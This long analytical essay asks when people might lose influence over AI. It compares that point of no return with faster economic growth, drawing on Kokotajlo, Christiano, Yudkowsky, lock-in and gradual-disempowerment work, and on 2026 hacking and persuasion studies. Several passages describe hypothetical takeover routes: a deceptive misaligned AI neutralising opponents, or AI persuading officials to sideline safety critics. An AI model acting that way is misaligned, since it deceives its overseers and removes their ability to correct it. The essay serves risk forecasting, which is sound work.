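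*Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes a "tipping level", an amount of pressure on the climate that leads to a particular consequence if it lasts long enough, from a "point of no return", a state beyond which the consequence is inevitable even if the pressure falls. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the world can exceed the tipping level for a time and still avoid the consequence. Kokotajlo's example of profitable AI could describe either stage. Companies might improve AI faster than safety methods for several years, and people might still be able to recover if the pace slowed soon enough. Scientists can estimate tipping levels from the climate of the distant past, but points of no return are hard to define even for ice sheets, and AI has no such record for estimating either.

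People may also find a way back that doesn't involve removing the original cause. Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, call a causal relation irreversible if undoing the cause does not undo the effect. Some of these effects can't be undone in practice by any means, as when someone burns a letter, but others can be undone some other way. If persuasion tools wrecked public debate, banning them might not repair it, but new institutions for settling disputed facts perhaps could. Anyone who considered only the ban would then put the point of no return too early.

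### Lock-in of values and institutions

Lock-in in the sense used so far, which is close to Ord's in *The Precipice*, is nearly the same as passing a point of no return. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) avoids defining lock-in by how hard an outcome is to change, for much the same reason that the LessWrong commenter gave. Such a definition must specify who is trying to change the outcome and what options they have, which is often difficult.

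They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a realistic chance afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict things like the weather. Examples include human extinction and a future in which independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, so that they can never again coordinate.

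According to *What is lock-in* (2025), which compares several researchers' uses of the term, Riedel had earlier defined lock-in more narrowly. Under that definition, values are locked in when a single AGI-based authority rules at the highest level and its values do not change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. Past regimes have failed for several reasons. Other states invaded them, their leaders died, new technology changed what people valued, or their own soldiers turned against them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. AGI could remove each of these causes:

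- **Loss of the original values.** An institution could store whole AI minds that understood its founders' intentions, and consult them when something new came up. With error-correcting codes and copies in many places, the stored values could survive almost any local accident.
- **Disloyal or changing staff.** AI systems could replace the officials and soldiers on whom a human ruler depends. To guard against drift, the institution could restart an unaltered copy of an early system and ask whether it agreed with a decision.
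- **Outside enemies.** An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

The step about staff is the least certain, because it requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to build these. If developers fail at this but keep building more powerful systems, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think misaligned AI will probably take control, which would also leave most people with no influence. They argue that such institutions are feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

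This kind of lock-in concerns what will happen, while the point of no return concerns what people can do, so either could occur without the other. Suppose a society has thought about its values for centuries and is very unlikely to change them, though it could do so by a vote. Its values are locked in, but the voters have lost none of their power. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its definition has the drawback of not distinguishing this society from one where somebody rashly made their first idea permanent. Conversely, if two misaligned AI systems were fighting for control of the world, the outcome might be very uncertain even though no human could affect it.

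Lock-in can happen gradually. Rulers could start with an institution stable enough to last a few decades, then extend that to centuries as their technology improved and they became surer of what they wanted. Their subjects might lose all influence in the first few years, while the rulers could keep changing course until they committed to one.

Some people might want to lock in something limited, such as a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation or a guarantee that future decisions stay democratic. Their deadline would be the date when someone else became able to lock in something incompatible.

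## Why the point of no return might come before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo has heard versions of the argument that AI would show up in economic statistics well before it could take control of the future from humans. Some people told him that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising world growth. Others thought that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to gross world product (GWP) growing by 8 percent a year by 2025. If they were right, the 24-year-old could treat faster growth as a warning and safely start her doctorate while the world economy was growing at 3 percent.

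Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the alarm could easily go off too late.

### Two capabilities and two delays

Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI. Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that anything else, such as fusion power or mining in space, would speed up world growth within about 20 years. Each event would therefore come some time after AI gained the necessary abilities. But the two events might require different abilities, and the delays might differ too:

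date when growth accelerates = *G* + *g*

date of the point of no return = *P* + *p*

Here *G* is the date when AI first has the abilities needed to raise growth, and *g* is the time people then take to use them widely enough to raise it. *P* is the date when AI first has abilities that could end people's influence, and *p* is the time from then until that influence is gone.

Suppose AI that can transform the economy arrives in 2030 but takes eight years to spread, while AI that can win control of the world arrives in 2034 and needs only one year to do so. The point of no return would then come in 2035, and growth would accelerate in 2038. Anyone who waited for growth to accelerate would be three years too late, even though the economically useful AI came first.

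Kokotajlo later explained that a noticeable acceleration meant growth of about 9 percent a year or more. That is roughly three times the present rate and less than half of Cotra's threshold.

Kokotajlo argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together, since they would have to show both that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. This seems right, but it supports only the claim that the dates may differ, not that the point of no return would come first. Kokotajlo accepts that it might come just as growth accelerates, or even years afterwards, and he labels the essay a strong opinion, lightly held. Still, he thinks it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return would come first. When he reviewed the essay later, he wrote that it probably would, and that most of the risk from AI came from such cases. He also reported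 that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first.

Kokotajlo needs a reason to think the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, not just that the two may come at different times. One possible reason is that growth may lag behind the technology. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, pointed out that a new technology can even slow growth at first. He quoted a textbook in which the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt argue that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring, and so may have initially reduced output and employment. If AI follows this pattern, measured growth could be lowest just when firms are adopting AI fastest.

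The other possible reason is the number of ways people could lose their influence. Kokotajlo lists about eight, and any one would be enough. As an invented example, suppose that growth is certain to accelerate eventually, and that there are six independent routes to a point of no return, each with a 10 percent chance of ever happening. Suppose also that no route tends to be quicker than growth, so all the dates are drawn from the same distribution. There is then a 47 percent chance that at least one route happens, and a 25 percent chance that at least one happens before growth accelerates. Slightly more than half of the danger comes before growth accelerates, only because there are several routes.

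In reality the routes are not independent, because a government could block most of them at once if it took the risks seriously, or leave most of them open if it ignored the risks. The number of routes therefore matters less than the example suggests, and the argument depends more on whether particular routes are quicker than transforming an economy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk version of the essay includes an objection to the counting argument. AI may be able to cause a point of no return in several ways, but it can be economically useful in many more, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent, and that by then AI might well be able to do the tasks needed for at least one of his routes. The diffusion lag strengthens this reply, since growth accelerates only once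 many firms use AI, while some of the routes need only one organisation to use it.

### Routes that could be quicker than growth

The simplest possibility is that AI could improve too fast for growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Kokotajlo suggests that the skills that matter for power might be closely related, so that AI goes quickly from doing everything badly and expensively to doing everything well and cheaply. Or AI might speed up research so much that developers build a series of better systems while firms are still installing the first one. Growth would then accelerate shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning.

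This route requires AI that can do most of the work of improving AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before makes the route more plausible than it was in 2020. The route could still fail if experiments, chips or data from the outside world hold progress back. The idea that all the important skills arrive together also looks weaker now, because AI has become excellent at writing code while robots still can't do most physical jobs. But Kokotajlo argues that if the skills arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come before or after the economically useful ones, so growth is a poor guide in that case too.

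A system might also win a political or military contest before it changed the economy. It would need to be very good at strategy and at predicting people, but it would not have to be cheap. Kokotajlo imagines a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run. No firm would pay that much to replace an accountant, but a faction competing for control of a large country might think it worth the price. Wars and political struggles can also end sooner than an industrial transformation, which requires people to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Kokotajlo's example is Hernán Cortés, who took two years to conquer Mexico.

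But many wars last much longer than that, and rivals can copy a technology or form an alliance against whoever has it. Military power also depends on industry. A country that wanted a million advanced drones would have to build them, which would raise its output. The route is therefore most convincing for politics, or for conflicts where a clever plan matters more than the amount of equipment.

Kokotajlo thinks even this sets the bar too high. A misaligned AI system would not have to defeat anyone if it could persuade the people in charge to keep ignoring those who wanted more safeguards. Even if the method its developers used to make it safe had failed, plenty of respected people would already believe the method had worked, and the system would only have to support them. Several such systems might compete and still share an interest in silencing their critics, much as European empires fought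 each other while they conquered other continents. In a variant, the AI has no aims of its own, and the leaders of a company or government project who dismiss the risks use their latest AI tools to win the argument.

This could happen quickly because it involves changing a few people's minds without building anything. Kokotajlo described the opposition at the time as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. The opposition is harder to ignore now that governments employ people to test the most capable models before release. Officials persuaded to ignore a warning might also change their minds after a serious accident, so the system would have to keep its critics sidelined until it was too powerful for anyone to stop.

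States could also keep the best AI to themselves. In something like a cold war, most of the world's best AI research might not be for sale. Growth would then stay ordinary even though the technology could have raised it, while the balance of power could shift a great deal. The AI would only need to be militarily or scientifically useful, but states would have to keep it secret and limit its use. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an analysis of how AI might concentrate economic power, concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow everyone else, but only through a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading. It is unclear whether either would make that effort. A country that did might still use the technology in its own economy, and the growth would show up in national figures.

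Companies also have strong reasons to sell what they build. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, within about a week of a government test of a pre-release version. But OpenAI gives only approved security users access to a version that refuses fewer requests for help with hacking. A company can therefore restrict a system's most dangerous abilities while selling the rest, which would let the system raise growth without giving everyone equal access to its power.

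Kokotajlo's list also includes the collapse of public reasoning described earlier. Persuasion tools would need only text and the phones people already own, so they could spread much faster than robots. But people could use the same systems to check facts.

Finally, AI might make it easier for someone to cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Destroying things often takes less time and fewer people than building them. Kokotajlo claimed in 2020 that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could make the world economy grow much faster. The claim about dozens of actors is doubtful, because even a terrible war or pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. If they could also regain control of their future, the disaster would not be a point of no return for humanity. Governments can also use AI to prevent some attacks or limit the harm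 they do.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes two scenarios in which growth could badly mislead someone who relied on it. In one, firms take years to put new technology into use, but a deceptive AI system needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. People have already had plenty of warning from weaker AI, which has become very profitable and caused smaller accidents, but growth stays near 3 percent until after the point of no return. It then jumps to 300 percent, which would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's doubling test.

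In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Having it do one full-time job would cost about $20 million a year, so few firms can afford it. The system nonetheless persuades officials that a few restrictions will keep it safe, and the point of no return soon passes. Because of the costs and restrictions, growth then accelerates only gradually, and the takeoff counts as slow. In both scenarios, growth starts to accelerate only after people have lost control, although the growth curves look very different.

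### European power before 1700

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. In the year 1000, nobody could have said whether Western powers, Eastern powers or neither would come to dominate the world. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Kokotajlo thinks that by then the outcome was fairly clear and people elsewhere could do little to change it. But the industrial revolution began only around 1760, and world growth didn't clearly pick up until around 1850. People elsewhere had thus passed something like a point of no return while GWP still seemed to follow its ancient trend.

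A critic replied that growth in individual countries was already remarkable by 1700. The critic measured growth by population, a reasonable stand-in for output in this period because most extra output went to feeding more people.

| Average population growth a year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

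Britain's growth rate nearly tripled after 1500, and the critic considered even the earlier rate of 0.14 percent very fast by historical standards. Kokotajlo conceded that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth would probably accelerate there first. Britain's later history supports him. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

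He maintained that most of his arguments still worked against the better measure. Spain's history gives some support for this. Spain conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, but its population grew hardly any faster between 1500 and 1700 than before. Someone watching population figures for a sign of Spain's growing power would have missed it. However, these figures may understate the change, since some Spaniards emigrated.

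The critic compared the British case to American output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubling again in seven. An observer might not be sure the economy had entered a new era until the end of the second doubling, although strange things would have been happening for several years. Kokotajlo found this plausible. He still thought the gap between lost influence and faster growth might be larger with AI, but accepted that the industrial revolution supported this less than he had thought.

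The date of 1700 is also debatable. The Mughal and Qing empires then ruled most of India and China, and Britain had barely begun to conquer India. For much of Asia, a historian could reasonably put the loss of influence a century later, when growth in Britain was already speeding up. Many colonies also won independence in the twentieth century, so their people regained some of the influence they had lost.

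Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy. He isn't sure what would correspond to a failure of AI alignment, and he notes that one could compare the internet with sailing ships and AI with steam engines, in which case the period of conquest might already be under way. The analogy shows that power has shifted before growth accelerated, at least for the peoples whom Europeans conquered early, and Kokotajlo claims little more than this. A single case chosen because it fits can't show how often this happens.

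### Hacking ability in a year of ordinary growth

Events in 2026 more directly test one premise, that AI can gain a strategically important skill while the economy grows normally. Governments, armies and AI companies depend on secure computer networks, so the ability to break into those networks is a source of power.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this ability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute then spent five months building a much harder one called Zero Energy. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range had stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier one, no deliberately planted way in.

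GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the range, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. It also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

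World output was growing at about 3.2 percent in the same year, so a skill that matters greatly for power arrived while growth was still well below Kokotajlo's 9 percent. AI capable of transforming the economy could still be close, since the same models can do many kinds of paid work and growth may be ordinary only because firms have been slow to use them. In the formula, *G* might be close or even past while *g* is long. Either way, the growth figures for 2026 did not reflect what the models could do to a network.

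Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits of the test. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than the test revealed.

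Cyber security also offers some evidence about the delay between AI gaining a skill and that skill having an effect. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by late September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

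A delay of months would be far shorter than the decades that factories took to benefit from electricity. But the attackers did not use skills comparable to those in the institute's test. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they exploited only familiar weaknesses, often with cheap, openly available models, and gained mainly in speed, scale and cost. The rise suggests that harmful uses can spread quickly when the tools are cheap, but it provides little evidence about how long a state or an AI system would need to turn better hacking into lasting control.

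These results concern the order in which AI gains its abilities and do not show that people have lost influence. If anything, people used their influence here, since a government body tested the new model before release and OpenAI launched it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted fewer restrictions. A point of no return would come only if such measures stopped working or nobody with the power to impose them still wanted to.

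### Persuasion with and without a willing listener

Persuasion matters to several of Kokotajlo's routes, and two experiments on it from 2026 seem at first to disagree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had proven skill at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

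The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This helps explain the AI's advantage, but its length and speed would not be restricted this way outside the experiment.

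In all of these conversations, however, people had agreed to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, some of them got a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

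Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of attitudes, covert persuasion had a barely detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

Part of the explanation is that 40 percent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for them. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a proper argument.

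The results of the two experiments are consistent. AI can be extremely persuasive when people are willing to listen, but a company that secretly tried to change public opinion through everyday chatbot use would struggle to get them to listen. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. They tested only one policy over eight weeks, with a chatbot that raised it at most once in a relevant session, so a longer or more aggressive campaign might have a larger effect.

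This evidence weakens the case for Kokotajlo's route in which chatbots soon wreck public debate by stealth, but it does less to weaken the one in which AI neutralises its opposition. An official who asks an AI system whether a safety method worked has raised the subject herself and wants a detailed answer, so her situation is much closer to the open conversation. She can also consult colleagues, rival experts and test results, which the participants in these experiments generally lacked. Neither experiment tested whether AI could keep a well-informed group from acting on a danger they could check for themselves.

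## Why it might come during or after the transformation, or not at all

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy before it could take over the world. A weaker version of a technology is easier to build than a stronger one, so it usually comes first. He thought AI slightly too weak to seize control would be almost as useful to firms and armies as AI that could, so someone would build it and others would pay for it. Growth would then speed up while people could still control AI.

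In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of AI takeover, goes through the essay passage by passage. In one passage, Christiano argues that a system that could take over the world would come before one that merely transforms it only if investors passed up enormous profits. If a company can raise $100 billion to train the dangerous system, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have justified raising $50 billion for the transformative one, because they would have had six months to profit from it.

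Christiano expected years, rather than months, to pass between AI that could raise growth to 50 percent a year and AI that could raise it to 100 percent. If he was right, the world would already be changing so fast that everyone would notice by the time the most dangerous systems appeared. The point of no return would then come during the transformation, and officials who had ignored AI risk when growth was 3 percent would have had some time to reconsider.

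He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the usual pattern. He thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which have quite similar brains but very different effects on the world. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or run an economy. Developers do train AI to be useful, so its usefulness should grow more steadily.

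### Friction that only dangerous AI could overcome

Yudkowsky doubts that a system with most of the technology would have most of the impact. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, and about 22 billion if each produces 1.001. The two reactors would be almost identical, but an engineer who had seen only the first would have little idea what the second could do.

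His other reply was that regulation would limit AI's effect on growth. By 2021, he pointed out, scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay, so AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed things up. Countries could also grow much richer by letting in more immigrants and building more houses, but their laws prevent it, and he expected those laws to stop AI from building houses too. In his view, AI that could quickly overcome this resistance would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. He therefore expected growth to stay near its trend until AI abruptly ended the world.

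Economic growth in 2026 has been ordinary, which fits this reply fairly well, but slow adoption by firms would explain it without regulation. Yudkowsky's argument also requires the friction to hold nearly everywhere, even though countries compete and some industries, such as software, face few rules. As an example, he said that AI could master self-driving cars but couldn't get them onto the roads unless it could also manipulate officials. Several American cities now have driverless taxis, and their operators got permission through the usual process, although it took years.

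Christiano had anticipated the point about delays. He expected weak AI to spread slowly, very powerful AI to spread quickly, and AI in between to spread at an intermediate speed. The disagreement is therefore about how long the intermediate stage lasts. If it lasts five years, firms have time to put the AI to work and growth accelerates, but five months is too short for most of them.

The argument about profits also proves less than it seems to. An AI company could please its investors by earning $100 billion a year and still add less than a thousandth to world output. Investors' greed is therefore a good reason to expect profitable AI before dangerous AI, but a much weaker reason to expect explosive growth first.

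### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at something like a coin flip if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped it was lower because governments might slow development down.

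In an interview the following week, Christiano put the risk of takeover within the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His main short-term worry was that AI companies were increasingly automating AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

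A takeover within three years would almost certainly come before the four-year doubling of world output in his test for a slow takeoff. To complete that doubling by the end of 2029, output would have to grow by about 25 percent in each of the next three years, but the OECD expects growth to stay close to its present rate.

Neither warning retracts Christiano's earlier argument, and he never treated a fast takeoff as impossible. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate, puts his probability of one at about a third. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano had also said in conversation that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years. Someone can consistently believe that economic change would usually come first and that the world may be heading for an exception, because AI research is accelerating while economic growth is still ordinary.

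Christiano's argument would look much weaker if AI could do nearly all AI research while economic growth and AI companies' revenue stayed close to trend. A small sign of this came in November, when Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that AI progress had doubled in speed. Yudkowsky's view would look weaker if world economic growth passed 10 percent a year for several years while people could still switch off any AI system they wanted to.

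### Losing influence because nobody needs people

People could also lose their influence without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to function. Employers need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and mistreating them risks strikes, tax evasion or mutiny. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their incentive to serve people's interests.

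People would still have formal powers such as voting and choosing what to buy, but these might matter less. Consumers have little influence if most spending comes from firms run by AI, and a vote has little effect if officials can safely ignore it. States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because a government that does not depend on its citizens' taxes can often ignore their demands.

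Losses in one area would make losses in the others more likely. Companies that earned most of a country's income with few employees could press for laws that suited them, and media produced by AI could make those laws seem natural. Competition would make the process hard to stop. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision might lose its customers to a faster rival, and a state that did so might fear falling behind its enemies. All this could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or planning a takeover, and each step might look sensible to whoever took it.

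The simple growth model described earlier, in which machines produce *AK* and workers produce *BL*, shows why much of this loss would come during or after rapid growth. Workers' share of income is

*BL* / (*AK* + *BL*)

If the number of workers and their productivity stay the same, *BL* is constant, and workers' share halves each time output doubles. For the share to fall from 60 percent to 6 percent, output has to rise tenfold, which takes between 12 and 13 years at 20 percent growth a year. During this period of record growth, people would lose most of the bargaining power that comes from their work.

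Wages could fall as AI got cheaper, and workers' share of income would then shrink faster than output grew. Political power also need not follow income. A ruler might automate the army and police long before most factories. Soldiers could then no longer protect a crowd by refusing to fire on it, even though the economy would still need the people in it. People would then lose some of their political power before growth accelerated.

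One objection is that AI could help people defend their interests. If every citizen had an assistant that understood politics and reliably pursued her goals, she might have more influence than she does now. But loyal assistants do not remove the competition between firms or states. A company's shareholders might all prefer that no company replaced its staff with AI. An AI that served them faithfully might still recommend replacing the staff because the company's rivals were about to replace theirs.

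Ownership might protect people too. Most pensioners do not work, yet governments in many democracies are careful not to offend them. But those governments still depend on the work of younger people, and a pension or a share is worth something only as long as courts and officials enforce the owner's claim. Norway is a more encouraging case, because it found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably in large part because it already had strong institutions. If the same is true of AI, people might lose influence late, but the best time to prevent that would be before the money from AI arrives.

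Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that institutions will stop needing people. In a note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated, he predicts that companies will hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify. People would do the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, as long as they can oversee the process at enough points. He accepts that AI improving AI entirely without people could disrupt this arrangement.

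His prediction may hold for years, but companies have a strong incentive to remove bottlenecks. The strongest evidence against Kulveit and colleagues would be a country in which AI did most of the work and ordinary voters still regularly got their way, for example on taxes, over the objections of the firms that owned the AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor also make a broader case against planning around a single deadline in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, and argue that the speed of each is limited.

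*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, divides adoption further. Individuals have to learn to use a product, which happens slowly but predictably. Then organisations and laws have to change, which is much less certain because many people have to agree. Better technology alone would not solve that problem. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though failing to modernise it does obvious harm.

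They conclude that people have many opportunities to shape the outcome. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Firms, regulators and courts can therefore intervene at many stages, and if one misses its chance, others still have theirs. They reject fast takeoff, but do not claim to know what will happen after the world they describe. They do not foresee a point of no return, but they do not claim that none will ever come.

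Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the social effects of AI are too unpredictable to plan around a date. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like, which predicted the technology very accurately but was mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged. They recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whenever it comes. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality.

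The economic half of this case has held up well. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but still expect growth of perhaps 4 to 5 percent over the next 10 to 15 years. Fast progress in 2026 does not refute the claim that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, and that a disappointing model should not make anyone more confident in it.

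But slow adoption by firms gives people time only if the danger also depends on adoption by firms. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that it often does not. An attacker can use AI to break into a hospital's network without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator. They argue instead that society can stay safe from misuse by helping defenders more than attackers, for instance by using AI to test the networks of schools and power grids. They admit that governments have been slow to do this. They also believe that people can control AI without first aligning it, but slow growth is not evidence for that.

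The most serious reply is that an AI company can use a system to build its successor without selling either of them, so the usual delays of deployment would not apply. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still become too capable for people to control. If so, most of the opportunities that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would never arise, because hospitals, courts and most regulators would have no part in the decision.

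Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones. They added that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because redesigning a system does not remove the obstacles outside it. By July 2026 Narayanan had made his position more conditional, writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that their framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity.

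He still thinks automating tasks is a long way from an intelligence explosion. He observes that AI now writes nearly all of the code at many software companies, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. METR's November assessment is harder to reconcile with this view, because METR measured the speed of progress itself, which had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a doubling falls short of an explosion, and a bottleneck may not be noticeable until it slows progress.

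One of their more specific predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's success against professional canvassers, described earlier, counts somewhat against this, although giving to charity does little harm to the donor.

Other forecasters were surprised too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and those who overestimated it were mainly the heads of AI companies, though only slightly. These forecasts were about what AI can do, so their record doesn't directly support anyone's forecast of how quickly the world will change as a result.

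Many people now expect AGI soon and transformation much later. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suggests that this is why they are not very worried. She proposes asking how many years of progress at the old pace fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work by 2028. Someone can largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor if their answer is two, but not if it is fifty.

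The answer matters less for forms of influence that do not depend on physical technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the two are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that this is not the most important question. AI could change how people think, or who makes decisions for them, even while most people still have jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. The clearest sign of this would be if an AI company removed people from its research process and progress kept accelerating. If instead AI did nearly all the individual tasks in AI research for several years and progress stayed only two or three times as fast as before, their critics would have to explain what was holding it back.

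Planners can see that the risk is worth preparing for without deciding whose forecast is right. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo discussed the future with Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil still gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Both thought the world needed a serious plan.

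### Chances that open late

Influence may also grow as AI improves, because people can use AI to work on safety. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Developers can fix the ways models cheat in training, and he expects this to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors while progress is fastest.

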